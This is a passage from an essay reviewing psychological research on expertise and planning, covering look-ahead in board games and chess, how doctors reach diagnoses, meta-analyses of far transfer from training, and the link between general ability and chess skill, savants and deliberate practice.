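In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues tried to do this with a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 10<sup>16</sup> possible unfinished positions, too many to memorise, but it is simple enough for a program to imitate how a particular person plays.

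The program first makes a rough judgement of each position $s$. It counts certain features of the board, multiplies each count $f_i$ by a weight $w_i$, and adds some random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$V(s) = \sum_i w_i f_i(s) + \varepsilon.$$

Shannon's formula for chess works in a similar way, with pieces as the main features. The program then looks ahead by trying some moves, dropping those that look bad, and extending whichever line currently seems best for both players by one more move. It updates its judgements and repeats this until it stops at a random point. Before each turn it also ignores some features at random, because people overlook things.

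Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the program separately to each of 40 people who had played against each other. It correctly predicted 41% of the moves left out of the fitting. A random guess on a half-full board would be right about 6% of the time. Versions without look-ahead, or without oversights, made worse predictions. The program also predicted roughly how long people would think (a correlation of 0.35) and which squares they would look at (0.54, measured in ten people with an infrared camera). Thirty observers who knew the game could tell its moves from human ones only 55% of the time.

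In the main experiment, 30 people played against computer opponents in five sessions. Their ratings rose by 90 Elo points on average, enough to score about 63 points in 100 games against an opponent who had previously been their equal. By the end, they planned about one move deeper, and the share of features they overlooked had fallen by about five percentage points. The researchers estimate that deeper planning added 36 Elo points and fewer oversights added 46, while slightly worse judgement of positions lowered ratings by 6.6.

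These figures add up to about 75 points, which leaves 15 unexplained, and the estimates for planning and attention each have a standard error of 11 or 12. We can't tell from the experiment which of the two mattered more, but the results suggest that both mattered. They also suggest that planning didn't improve just because people thought for longer, since they played faster in the later sessions.

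The program probably also overestimates how far ahead people look, partly because it often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing. It estimated a typical depth of four to six moves, more than players reported. When the researchers made it stop earlier, the estimated depths were lower but still increased with practice.

The results were similar in a much larger sample of 1,000 people, chosen at random from those who had played at least 100 games on a mobile app. These players also came to plan deeper and overlook less. Unlike the laboratory players, they got better at judging positions too, perhaps because they were worse at it to begin with.

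The result of a time-pressure test fits least well. Another 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. They planned about 0.6 moves deeper with 20 seconds than with 5, but they didn't play any better. According to the fitted program, people with more time also overlooked more, which cancelled the benefit. That may be right, but it would be odd for people to overlook more when they have more time, and the researchers inferred the oversights from the same moves they were trying to explain. Until someone measures the oversights separately, I would treat the 36 points from deeper planning with some caution.

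### Why recognition and look-ahead are hard to separate

Van Opheusden and colleagues also asked players to rebuild positions from memory. Better players did this more accurately, specifically for the features that the program uses to judge positions. The researchers suggest that this partly explains why better players look further ahead, since people who see these features more clearly can judge more positions in the same time.

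Gobet had already proposed, similarly, that chess players recognise patterns in the positions they imagine as well as in the one on the board, which helps them continue a line or decide when to stop. He and Simon made this point in the title of their 1998 reply to Holding, *Pattern recognition makes search possible*.

Gobet and Waters (2023), responding to the four-in-a-row study in *Searching for answers*, accept that players searched deeper as they improved but describe the game as relatively simple. A simple game has fewer patterns to learn. Van Opheusden and colleagues themselves expect that experts in chess or Go also owe part of their advantage to knowing features that beginners would never think of. The split between planning and attention in four-in-a-row is therefore weak evidence about the split in chess.

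Some of the same researchers later studied real chess. In *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025) examined two positions common in online games, with more than 12,000 human moves in each. In one, a strong chess program chose the same move whether it looked one move ahead or 15. In the other, the deeper search found a move that raised the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points.

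People with more time played better only in the position where looking ahead helped, and weaker players gained the most. The stronger players already chose quite good moves in the fastest games, perhaps through recognition or very quick calculation, or because they had seen such a common position before. In a separate study of over 12 million online games, Russek and colleagues found that people think longer in positions where thinking helps more. They also found that stronger players do this more, so part of a strong player's skill is knowing when to plan.

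*Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes tree search, the method used in the four-in-a-row program, as the main framework for modelling human planning. Tree search suits board games because the rules determine every possible move, whereas in most of life a planner has to think of the options first.

### Does the look-ahead work outside chess?

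If look-ahead depends on familiar patterns, it should get worse as the patterns become less familiar, even within chess. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2009), in *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, tested this with experts who specialised in different openings. On problems from their own openings, the experts did about as well as players rated 200 points higher. They also looked further ahead and considered fewer moves than they did on problems from other openings.

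We would expect this if planning is learned but tied to its domain. But Chassy and Gobet estimate that a grandmaster outside familiar openings would still play like a master, so much of the skill carries over to other kinds of chess position.

Familiar patterns can also interfere with planning. In *Inflexibility of experts*, the same three researchers gave players problems with a familiar solution and a better but less familiar one. Experts who noticed the familiar solution often missed the better one, and performed about as well as players rated 600 points lower.

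Researchers have used a puzzle called the Tower of London to test whether chess players plan better outside chess. It has three pegs and three coloured balls, and people must work out the moves that turn one arrangement into another. Like chess, it requires them to imagine a sequence of moves before making the first one.

Unterrainer and colleagues' *Planning abilities and chess* (2006) compared 25 chess players with 25 non-players on the puzzle. The chess players were ordinary club players with an average rating of 1683. They scored 0.72 standard deviations higher than the non-players, and their lead was larger on the hardest problems. The two groups did equally well on tests of reasoning and working memory, so general intelligence doesn't seem to explain the difference. But the chess players also took longer, especially on problems they got wrong, so they may have scored higher because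 they were more persistent rather than better at planning.

*Revising Superior Planning Performance in Chess Players* (Unterrainer, Kaller and colleagues, 2011) tested this by limiting planning time. The chess players, with an average rating of 1809, were now ahead by only 0.25 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. This supports the idea that patience explained the earlier result. However, the margin of error runs from −0.34 to 0.84, so an advantage as large as the one in 2006 is still possible. A time limit might also stop people from using a real skill at looking ahead, as it does in blitz.

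*Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* (Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić, 2025) tested much stronger players. The 25 Argentine players had an average rating of 2405 and included seven grandmasters. They and 25 psychology students of similar age each solved five Tower of London problems without a time limit. The chess players got 97.6% right, making only three mistakes in total, while the students got 72%. The gap was 1.23 standard deviations, but the researchers did not measure intelligence or how long anyone took.

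Another test by Campitelli and colleagues makes me doubt that look-ahead is the whole explanation. It used three short questions with tempting wrong answers, such as how much a ball costs if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but the right one is 5. The chess players got 69% of these questions right and the students 25%, an even larger gap than on the puzzle. The questions need hardly any planning, but people who check their first idea do better on them, so chess players may do well on both tests partly because they are careful.

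Whatever explains chess players' advantage on the Tower of London, the puzzle is much like chess. It has a few fixed rules, everything is in view, and the experimenter supplies the goal. Planning a career or starting a company requires finding out what the options are and what each would lead to, and none of these studies tested that. They also compared people who already played chess with people who didn't, so good planners may be more likely to take up the game and stay with it. Masters clearly plan during games, but the evidence that they plan unusually well elsewhere comes from this one puzzle, and their advantage on it shrinks when they have to hurry.

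## How doctors reach a diagnosis

Doctors deal with many different problems, so researchers can check whether doctors who solve one also solve others. If hard problems need general problem-solving, the same doctors should do well across them, as many researchers once expected. *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition* (Servant-Miklos, 2018) traces this expectation to the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon (who also studied chess masters' memory). In the 1950s, Newell and Simon began to treat people as general problem-solvers whose methods didn't depend on the subject. On this view, a good doctor would have a diagnostic skill that worked on any patient, and medical schools could teach it.

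### The same method at every level

In the early 1970s, research groups at Michigan State University and at McMaster University in Canada watched doctors and medical students examine people playing patients. At Michigan State, the doctors and students thought aloud. The McMaster group filmed them, then later played back the videos and asked what they had been thinking. Norman reports that both groups found the same method. Within a few minutes, the doctors and students thought of several possible diagnoses, then gathered information to support or rule out each one.

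Experts didn't think of more hypotheses than medical students or think of them sooner, but their hypotheses were better, and the accuracy of the early ones strongly predicted the final diagnosis. *Clinical problem‐solving by medical students* (Neufeld, Norman and colleagues, 1981) compared students from three classes with doctors, and also followed 22 students from before their hospital training until the year after they graduated. Diagnoses and treatment decisions improved with education, but most measures of reasoning did not change. The only one that rose with both education and success was a score for the content of the hypotheses.

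A doctor's success on one case was also a poor predictor of success on another. Correlations between scores on different cases were typically between 0.1 and 0.3, so one score explained at most about 9% of the variation in another. Arthur Elstein, of the Michigan State group, called this content specificity. Most researchers concluded that diagnosis depends on what a doctor knows about the particular disease, and stopped looking for a general skill.

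According to Servant-Miklos, McMaster's medical school rebuilt its curriculum around problem-solving skills between 1977 and 1984, then dropped this approach in 1993 because so many of its students were failing the national exam. That is only one school, and its students may have failed for other reasons.

Everyone in these studies could form and test hypotheses, so that ability couldn't explain why some did better than others. They may still all have needed it, so the studies don't show that doctors could manage without general reasoning.

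### What a weak correlation can hide

The name "content specificity" implies that scores differ between cases because the cases require different knowledge. Norman, Tugwell and colleagues (1985) tested this in *Knowledge and clinical problem-solving*. They gave simulated patients to hospital trainees and students, systematically varied how similar the problems were, and added a multiple-choice test on each diagnosis. If knowledge explained the weak correlations, scores should have agreed much better when the problem was the same.

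On three of the four measures of problem-solving, scores correlated weakly even when people saw the same problem twice, and whether problems had similar content made no difference. None of the four measures was related to the multiple-choice results.

Poor measurement could produce this pattern. If two tests each have reliability $\rho$, meaning that repeating either test would give scores that correlate at $\rho$, then

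$$r_{\text{observed}} = \rho \times r_{\text{true}}.$$

If, for example, scores correlated at 0.3 on the same problem and 0.2 on different problems, the true correlation between people's ability on different problems would be about 0.67, high enough to be consistent with a substantial general skill. Kreiter and Bergus ask in *Case Specificity* whether the whole effect is an artefact of measurement. They point out that measures of clinical skill are much less precise than measures of something like thumb length.

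But the same doctor may really reason differently on two occasions, so inconsistent scores don't always mean the test is faulty. In *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?*, Mason, Locke and colleagues (2020) reviewed 25 studies and found that the patient, the doctor and the setting affected clinical reasoning.

A much larger study suggests that students' performance depends more on the particular question than on the case. In *How specific is case specificity?*, Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006) analysed three Canadian licensing exams taken by 6,342 graduating students. Each exam had several questions on each of about 35 written cases. About 80% of the error in students' scores came from differences between questions about the same case, so a student could easily get one question about a patient right and the next one wrong. Relatively little of the error came from differences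 between cases.

This might mean that medical knowledge comes in pieces much smaller than a disease, or that single questions are unreliable. Overall differences between students accounted for the least variation, but they had all just finished medical school, so they probably differed less in general ability than most people do. The correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 are therefore good evidence that one case is a bad test of a doctor, but much weaker evidence that general ability doesn't matter.

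### One patient, two ways

*On the origin of intermediate effects in clinical case recall* (Schmidt and Boshuizen, 1993) uses a case that a doctor can diagnose either by recognition or by causal reasoning. A 27-year-old man comes to the emergency room after four days of fever and shaking chills. His temperature is 41°C. He gets short of breath on the stairs, and he recently lost the sight in his right eye for about 45 seconds. He has puncture wounds inside his left elbow, and he says a cat bit him a week ago. He also has a heart murmur, a blood pressure of 110/40, and red blood cells in his urine.

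An experienced doctor may recognise almost at once that a feverish young man with needle marks and a leaking heart valve probably has acute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the valve, from injecting drugs. One specialist in internal medicine remembered one such case almost entirely as a septic young man with signs of drug use, a damaged valve and clots.

A doctor who had never seen such a patient could work out the diagnosis from how the body functions. The patient probably made up the story about the cat to explain the needle marks. A dirty needle carries bacteria into the blood, which causes fever. The bacteria settle on the aortic valve, which normally stops blood from flowing back into the heart between beats. The valve starts to leak, causing the murmur, the low second number in the blood pressure and the shortness of breath. Small clumps break off the valve and travel through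 the blood. One briefly blocks the supply to the eye, and others damage the kidneys, so blood gets into the urine.

Causal reasoning is slower, and it can start from a false premise. One fourth-year student explained the case in 42 linked statements. The student suspected drug use but also believed the story about a cat bite, and blamed the bite for the bacteria. One of the specialists used only 10 statements and did not mention the bacteria.

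Neither method is planning in itself. The causal explanation uses a model of the body, but only to explain what has already happened.

### What doctors recognise

Schmidt and Boshuizen attribute the specialist's short answer to encapsulation, in which practice packs long chains of causes into single concepts. A student has to connect the fever, the chills and the fast pulse to bacteria in the blood, while an experienced doctor just thinks "sepsis". Encapsulation resembles chunking in chess, except that the doctor can unpack the concept and recover the details.

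*On Acquiring Expertise in Medicine* (Schmidt and Boshuizen, 1993) describes an experiment that tested whether experts had forgotten the biology. Twenty people at different levels of expertise thought aloud about a patient with an inflamed pancreas, then explained the illness. Experts mentioned less biology than students while thinking aloud, but 56% of what they said overlapped with their later explanations, compared with 15% for novices. This suggests that the experts were still using the biology, in condensed form.

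Doctors also seem to learn an illness script for each disease, which is a typical story of who tends to get it, what goes wrong in the body, and which symptoms follow. In a 1987 study, Hobus and colleagues showed family doctors a picture of each of 32 patients, a short medical history and the main complaint. Experienced doctors diagnosed almost 40% correctly and new doctors 27%. In a second experiment, experienced doctors got twice as many right as new doctors, but when the researchers removed the picture and history, the experienced doctors' score fell by about half and the new doctors' score hardly changed. Most of the experienced doctors' advantage in that experiment therefore came from knowing which people tend to get which diseases.

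Memories of individual patients can also influence a diagnosis. Allen, Norman and Brooks taught first-year medical students rules for diagnosing skin diseases and let them keep the rules in front of them. The students then practised on photographs. They later correctly diagnosed 94% of test photographs that resembled a practice photograph of the same disease, but only 38% of those that resembled one of a different disease.

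Norman describes another experiment, in which trainee doctors read heart tracings that were hard to interpret. Their accuracy fell from 46% to 23% if they had earlier seen a patient of the same age, sex and occupation with a different heart problem, even though knowing that a patient is a banker doesn't help to interpret a tracing. The same doctor could therefore be inconsistent, depending on which patients they had seen earlier.

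*Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making* (Elstein and Schwarz, 2002) concludes that doctors use recognition for easy cases and test hypotheses systematically only for difficult ones. Which cases are easy depends on the doctor's knowledge and experience. Studies of medical students partly support combining the two methods. Students told to rely on recognition diagnosed skin diseases about as accurately as students told to examine the features carefully. Those who started with recognition and then checked did about 10% better, much as chess players improve on their first idea by looking ahead.

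### Why experts can remember less

Chess masters remember positions better than weaker players, but experienced doctors often remember less about a patient than students do. Schmidt and Boshuizen tested 24 specialists in internal medicine, 72 medical students from three different years, and 24 first-year students of other health subjects. Everyone read the endocarditis case, about 270 words long, and wrote down what they remembered.

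With three and a half minutes to read, all three groups of medical students remembered more than either the specialists or the beginners. With 30 seconds, the specialists and the final-year students remembered the most. Reading time made little difference to the specialists, who also made the most accurate diagnoses.

Encapsulation can explain this. The specialists' recall contained about five times as many summaries as even the final-year students' recall. The phrase "septic condition" covers 26 of the 71 statements in the text, so a doctor who writes it down seems to have forgotten a great deal. Students remember the details better because they have to work through them, but only if they have time.

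In a second experiment, Schmidt and Boshuizen asked people to say everything they knew about endocarditis, for either 30 seconds or three and a half minutes, before reading the case for 30 seconds. Students who talked for longer remembered more of the case, but specialists did not. This experiment is better evidence than the first, because the researchers varied how much knowledge people had in mind.

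The effect isn't very reliable, though. *A failure to reproduce the intermediate effect in clinical case recall* (1998) repeated most of the first experiment with four cases. Diagnoses again improved with expertise, but students didn't remember more than specialists. In *Inducing Expertise Shifts in Clinical Case*, Wimmers, Schmidt and colleagues (2005) found that instructions to analyse a case in detail affected only the experts' recall. They suggest that experts remember more only when something disrupts how they normally read a case. Unlike a chess player, who needs to know where every piece is, a doctor gains little from remembering every normal test result.

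### When recognition fails

If experts can unpack their concepts, they should return to reasoning about causes when a case is hard enough. Norman and colleagues found this in 1994 with very difficult kidney cases. Expert kidney specialists used far more basic science than novices did, and were much more successful.

It is less clear how doctors reason about cases outside their specialty. Schmidt and Boshuizen cite a study by Patel, Arocha and Groen in which doctors gave more causal explanations for such cases. But Rikers, Schmidt and Boshuizen (2000), in *Knowledge encapsulation and the intermediate effect*, concluded that experts process cases inside and outside their specialty in essentially the same way.

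*Specificity of Expertise in Clinical Reasoning* (Joseph and Patel, 1986) compares how four endocrinologists, who specialise in hormones, and five cardiologists diagnosed a thyroid case. All five cardiologists recognised an underactive thyroid. Three noticed that it had become severe, and only one identified the autoimmune disease behind it. The paper also analyses one doctor from each group in detail. The cardiologist considered more possible diagnoses but gave very few causal explanations, while the endocrinologist gave many.

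A comparison of two doctors is weak evidence, but it suggests a way to reconcile these results. Causal reasoning about a thyroid requires knowing how thyroids work, so doctors can fall back on such reasoning only in areas they understand. The nephrologists were working on kidneys, their own specialty, so their success fits the view that reasoning is learned but specific to a domain at least as well as the view that hard problems need a general ability.

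### From diagnosis to treatment

Diagnosis is close to classification, which means assigning a case to a category. Elstein and Schwarz give Bayes's theorem as the standard rule for revising a diagnosis in the light of evidence. For two diseases $A$ and $B$ and evidence $e$,

$$\frac{P(A \mid e)}{P(B \mid e)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(e \mid A)}{P(e \mid B)}.$$

If a patient's symptoms fit diseases $A$ and $B$ equally well but $A$ is ten times as common, then $A$ is ten times as likely. This calculation doesn't involve choosing actions, so a system could do it perfectly without planning anything.

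Real diagnosis involves some planning, because a doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. A doctor who suspects endocarditis has to consider what each test might show and whether it is worth the delay. Participants in the endocarditis experiment didn't have to do this planning, because they were given all the findings on half a page.

Treating a patient over time requires much more planning. *Categorizing Patients in a Forced-Choice Triad Task* gives the example of a woman with badly controlled diabetes who should inject insulin several times a day. She lives alone, has little family support, and has such severe arthritis that she can't use a needle. Her diagnosis is clear, but her doctor still has to find a treatment she can manage. The man with endocarditis will need antibiotics for weeks and perhaps a new valve, and his doctors have to plan for the possibility that he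 goes back to injecting drugs.

Researchers know far less about how doctors choose and manage treatment than about how they reach a diagnosis. Norman noted in 2005 that nearly all research on clinical reasoning was about diagnosis, and *Management reasoning scripts* (Cook, Stephenson and colleagues, 2022) still described empirical research on management as limited. One reason, according to *Contextual factors and clinical reasoning*, is that a diagnosis is easier to study than a treatment plan, which has to suit the patient's circumstances and preferences.

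Cook and colleagues watched ten short videos of doctors discussing treatment with simulated patients. The doctors mostly followed a prepared sequence, such as explaining the condition, listing the options and comparing their costs. They could use the same outline for high blood pressure or diabetes, so some of what looks like planning may be routine. Following a routine could also make treatment worse. One doctor fluently explained the treatment, recommended a drug and arranged the next visit without letting the patient speak.

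The better doctors adapted the routine to the patient, and Cook and colleagues suggest that these doctors did this partly by imagining how different plans would turn out. Their evidence is weak, because they couldn't tell from the videos whether a doctor was thinking ahead or following a habit, and because four of the ten conversations were scripted.

Medicine is therefore a good example of skill without much planning only when the case is familiar and someone else has already collected the findings. A system that diagnosed such cases better than any doctor might still be unable to manage the patient's care over the following weeks.

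## What practice transfers and what experts bring to it

If people solved hard problems with a general ability, practising one kind of problem might strengthen that ability and help with other kinds. Psychologists have looked for this effect for more than a century. In 1901, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise judging the areas of rectangles until they were much more accurate. Their judgement of other shapes of the same size improved less than half as much. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements.

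Later researchers distinguish near transfer, which is improvement on tasks similar to the one practised, from far transfer, which is improvement on tasks unlike it. Studying analytic geometry helps students learn calculus because the two subjects overlap. Far transfer from Latin grammar to calculus probably doesn't occur, although many schoolteachers have hoped that studying Latin trains the mind.

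### Chess lessons, music lessons and memory training

Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, pooled experiments on children who learned chess or music, or who trained their working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it). Studies like these measure the effect of training in standard deviations:

$$g \approx \frac{\text{gain of trained group} - \text{gain of control group}}{\text{standard deviation before training}}.$$

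On an IQ test, where the standard deviation is 15 points, an effect of 0.2 is worth three points.

The average effect on school subjects and general mental abilities was 0.34 for chess, 0.16 for music and 0.12 for memory training. These averages may overstate the benefit, because many of the control groups carried on as usual, and children who get an exciting new activity may try harder on the tests afterwards. An active control group, which gets some other new activity, allows for this. The effect of music was 0.25 against groups that carried on as usual and 0.03 against active control groups. For memory training, the effects were 0.18 and 0.05. Only one chess study had an active control group, and its effect was 0.10.

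Memory training improved performance on other memory tasks (near transfer), and the effect was nearly as large against active control groups (0.44) as against passive ones (0.46).

Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, then combined whole meta-analyses, covering 1,555 measured effects. They added studies of adults, older people and children with learning disabilities, as well as studies of video games and games that involve exercise. They also corrected for publication bias, which arises because striking results are more likely to be published. A typical study had only about 20 people per group, but reliably detecting an effect of 0.3 takes about 175. Small studies that find a statistically significant effect therefore usually overestimate it. One correction plots each study's effect against its margin of error and estimates what a perfectly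 precise study would find.

| Average effect on tests taken straight after training | All control groups | All, corrected for publication bias | Active control groups only | Active only, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory training, on other memory tasks | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Memory training, on unlike tasks | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| All types of training, on unlike tasks | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

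The zero in the last row partly reflects how Sala and colleagues chose their estimates. When the main correction gave no clear evidence of an effect, they generally used whichever estimate was closest to zero, which pushes the average towards zero. This hardly affects the conclusion, however. When they pooled every far-transfer result that had an active control group, without correction, the average was 0.03, with a margin of error from 0.00 to 0.07. Even the top of that range is only about one IQ point.

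Near transfer may also be less impressive than it looks, because people who train on one memory task may pick up tricks that work on similar tasks without being able to hold more in mind. In an extreme case, Steve Faloon's digit training did not improve his memory for letters at all.

### Is music an exception?

In a later study of music lessons, Sala and Gobet combined 254 effects from 54 studies. The average effect was 0.18, but it was close to zero against active control groups. Bigand and Tillmann (2021) reanalysed the data in *Near and far transfer* and noticed that some of these comparisons were unfair. In several studies, the control group had lessons in the sounds of language, and then both groups took a test on that subject. The control group needed only near transfer to do well, while the music group needed far transfer.

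They removed 21 comparisons of this kind, along with a few outliers and the studies that hadn't tested the children before the lessons, and the average rose to 0.23. The objection to the control groups is a good one, but the new average still includes many studies in which the control group did nothing special. The difference between active and passive control groups was no longer statistically significant, but it may still exist.

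In *Cognitive Training* (2023), Gobet and Sala stood by their conclusion that the overall effect of far transfer is null. Others still find small benefits. Román-Caballero and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.26 for children who learn an instrument. But according to *Cognitive enrichment through art* (James, Tingaud and colleagues, 2024), that analysis found gains in reading and short-term memory, and none in mathematics or general intelligence.

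James and colleagues also describe their earlier trial with 69 children aged about ten. Some learned string instruments in a class orchestra, and the rest had ordinary music lessons with listening, theory and singing. After two years, the orchestra group scored higher on tests of memory, attention and reasoning. This is unusually good evidence for research on music training, because both groups had equally frequent lessons. But the trial was small, assigned whole classes rather than individual children, and used only one test for each ability.

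A much larger study, *Impact of Education and Music Training on the Development of Abstract Thinking* (Morfoisse, Becuwe and colleagues, 2026), found nothing similar. It tested 528 children aged four to eight, about half of whom attended schools with compulsory violin lessons. The tasks were increasingly distant from music: spotting a changed note in a melody, spotting a change in a row of animals, and finding the odd shape among six quadrilaterals. The violinists had no clear advantage even on the melodies. However, the schools had volunteered for the lessons, so the two groups may have differed from the start, and the youngest children had learned little written music.

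### A benefit that took a year to appear

The best recent evidence for far transfer comes from a trial in Mainz, Germany. Berger, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Working-Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills*, followed 572 first-graders in 31 classes. Fifteen randomly chosen classes did computer-based memory training for half an hour a day over five weeks, in place of German or mathematics lessons. The other classes had their normal lessons.

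Right after the training, the trained children were better at memory tasks but not yet at the other skills that later improved. Six months later they were ahead in geometry and on a test of reasoning with patterns, and after about a year they were also better at holding back impulsive responses. The effect sizes for these later gains were between 0.24 and 0.38. Three years after the training, the trained children were 16 percentage points more likely to enter the academic type of secondary school.

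This doesn't contradict the zeros in the table, because Sala and colleagues left out later follow-ups, which were too rare to analyse. Berger and colleagues suggest that a better working memory helps children get more out of everything they learn afterwards. One weakness is that the teachers supervised the training, so they knew which classes had it. Another is that information about secondary schools came from the parents of only 393 children.

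Other recent trials disagree with each other. Deja, Zając-Lamparska and Trempała (2025), in *Executive attention training effects in children aged 4 and 6 years*, report far transfer from attention training, with a larger effect at four than at six. But *Cognitive control training with domain-general response inhibition does not change children's brains* (2024) reports no effect from training children to hold back responses. Far transfer may occur in young children under some conditions, but it is small and hard to reproduce. Nothing suggests that chess practice makes people good planners in general.

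### What failed transfer leaves open

Becoming a chess master could still require a good deal of general ability, even if chess practice doesn't improve it. Similarly, being tall helps people play basketball, even though practice doesn't make them taller.

One version of the view that hard problems need general problem-solving holds that practice at one hard problem builds the general ability. The results on transfer therefore count against only that version. They provide very little evidence about whether someone could acquire the skill without already having the general ability. If Berger and colleagues' explanation is right, general abilities matter most while people are learning.

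Chess players have more general ability than other people, on average. Sala and Gobet found that players outscore non-players by half a standard deviation on tests of mental ability, so the average player does better than about 69% of non-players. Since chess lessons don't seem to cause this difference, Sala and Gobet think people who do well on such tests are more likely to take up chess and excel at it.

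In *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill*, Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants to test whether, among people who already play chess, better players also score higher on cognitive tests. Chess skill correlated at about 0.24 with reasoning, and about equally with short-term memory, mental speed and general knowledge. At that correlation, the better reasoner of two randomly chosen players would also be the better chess player about 58% of the time.

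The correlation with reasoning was weaker for stronger and older players:

| Group | Correlation between reasoning and chess skill |
|---|---|
| Players without a rating | 0.32 |
| Players with a rating | 0.14 |
| Children and teenagers | 0.32 |
| Adults | 0.11 |
| Average rating below 2000 | 0.10 |
| Average rating of 2000 or more | −0.10 |

(The difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance.)

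Ericsson, who trained Faloon, argued that experts' acquired skills gradually take over from their general abilities, until the latter no longer matter. The table fits that idea. The idea would also support the view that narrow skill can exist without general ability, because it suggests that people need general ability only while they are acquiring the skill.

### Why the correlation might shrink anyway

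But the correlation would shrink among strong players even if general ability mattered just as much to them. Suppose that the spread of skill in some group is $u$ times the spread in the whole population. If intelligence and skill have a correlation of $r$ in the population, then under standard assumptions their correlation in the group is

$$r' = \frac{ur}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2r^2}}.$$

If chess skill depended only on intelligence and practice, and these were equally important and unrelated to each other, intelligence and skill would have a correlation of 0.71 in the population. Among the best 1% of players, the spread of skill would be only about 0.31 times as wide, and the correlation would fall to 0.30, even though intelligence mattered exactly as much to them as to everyone else. The most intelligent of these players would also tend to have practised the least, since a player weaker on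 one count can reach the top 1% only by being stronger on the other.

Something like this may have happened in Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet's study of young British players. Within a small elite group, IQ and chess skill were negatively correlated (−0.51), and the more intelligent children practised less.

It is hard to say how much of the drop in the table comes from this effect. Rated players' ratings had an average standard deviation of 148 points, while Burgoyne and colleagues take 200 as normal. Using the formula in reverse raises the correlation for rated players from 0.14 to about 0.19, still well below 0.32. But if the full range of players has a standard deviation of 300, the corrected figure is 0.28, and most of the drop disappears. The drop might also have more to do with age or the type of measurement than with skill, because nearly all the unrated players were children, and they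 took a chess test instead of earning tournament ratings.

In remarks that the American Council on Science and Health quotes in *Chess Success*, the researchers offer a similar explanation, suggesting that the best players are a "winnowed" group who "all tend to be fairly bright". In the five studies that reported IQ, the average was about 120, higher than roughly 91% of people.

So the evidence doesn't show whether strong players need general ability. The tests also measured reasoning and memory rather than planning. The Tower of London puzzle comes closer to measuring planning, but chess players' results on it also leave open what the players were like before they took up chess.

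### Who plans the practice?

In 1993, Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer argued that expertise comes mainly from deliberate practice, which means doing exercises designed to correct specific weaknesses. At a Berlin music academy, the best violin students had practised alone for about 7,400 hours by age 18, compared with about 3,400 for students training to be music teachers. Later research found that practice explains less than Ericsson thought. In 2014, Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald estimated that it accounts for about a quarter of the differences in skill at games.

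Deliberate practice takes planning even if the skill it produces doesn't. A chess player who keeps losing endgames they should win has to notice the pattern, trace it to rook endings, find suitable exercises, and spend a month of evenings on them instead of on openings. Then the player has to check whether the practice worked and try something else if it didn't. These steps are separate from choosing moves in a game, and they are planning in the ordinary sense because they involve a goal, a model of one's own weaknesses, and a comparison of ways to address them.

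But someone else can plan a player's practice. Before his daughters were born, the Hungarian teacher László Polgár decided to raise them to excel at something, and he settled on chess. One of them, Judit, became a grandmaster at 15 and later reached the world's top ten. Children who start at six usually have parents and coaches to organise their practice. Starting early also seems to help. Gobet and Campitelli found that players who had started by age 12 had a 24% chance of reaching international level, compared with 2% for those who started later.

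A young player can follow a plan that somebody else made, like the runner who learned Faloon's system from Chase and Ericsson. But a good pupil still has to try the advice in unfamiliar positions and notice when it fails, which a coach can't do for them. Human expertise therefore almost certainly depends on someone's planning, but it is unclear how much of that planning the expert must be able to do.

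### Great skill with low general ability

People who have the narrow skill without the general ability would help answer this question, and savants come closest. They have a striking skill alongside a disability, often autism, and many score low on intelligence tests.

In 1965, the psychiatrist William Horwitz and his colleagues described identical twins who could say what day of the week a date fell on, even for dates thousands of years away. Their IQs were between 60 and 70, and they had trouble with simple arithmetic. Most people couldn't match them without learning a method first.

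Later experiments by Beate Hermelin and Neil O'Connor suggest that savants with the twins' skill use regularities in the calendar rather than memory alone. For instance, April and July always begin on the same weekday, and the calendar usually repeats after 28 years. Savants often pick up such patterns without teaching, by spending a lot of time with calendars. So people who score very low on tests of general ability can learn, as well as perform, a skill that is far beyond most others.

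Calendar calculation is also easy for a machine. A few lines of code can find the weekday of any date, so the task is more like the arithmetic a pocket calculator does than like chess.

Languages are a harder case. The linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli studied a man called Christopher, who could read and write in at least 15 languages. He scored as low as 42 on one test of non-verbal intelligence and lived in sheltered accommodation because he couldn't look after himself. He learned words and word endings in new languages remarkably quickly, but he was worse at grammar that differed from English, and he tended to translate word by word even when the result made little sense. Drexler's ideal translator would need to understand what the text was about, and Christopher's skill largely didn't extend to that.

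Savants' skills are mostly in music, drawing, arithmetic, calendars and spatial tasks such as building models, rather than in work like running a company. A person can practise the savant skills alone and get clear, immediate feedback. This fits the idea that narrow skill is easiest to acquire where the material is regular and the feedback is good. Narrow AI had its early successes under the same conditions. But low test scores don't prove that a savant can't plan, and few studies have measured savants' planning directly.

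### People who lose the ability to plan

Brain injuries offer a different kind of evidence, because they can damage planning in adults who have already learned a skill. In 1991, the neuropsychologists Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three patients with frontal lobe injuries who did well on intelligence tests but whose daily lives were badly disorganised.

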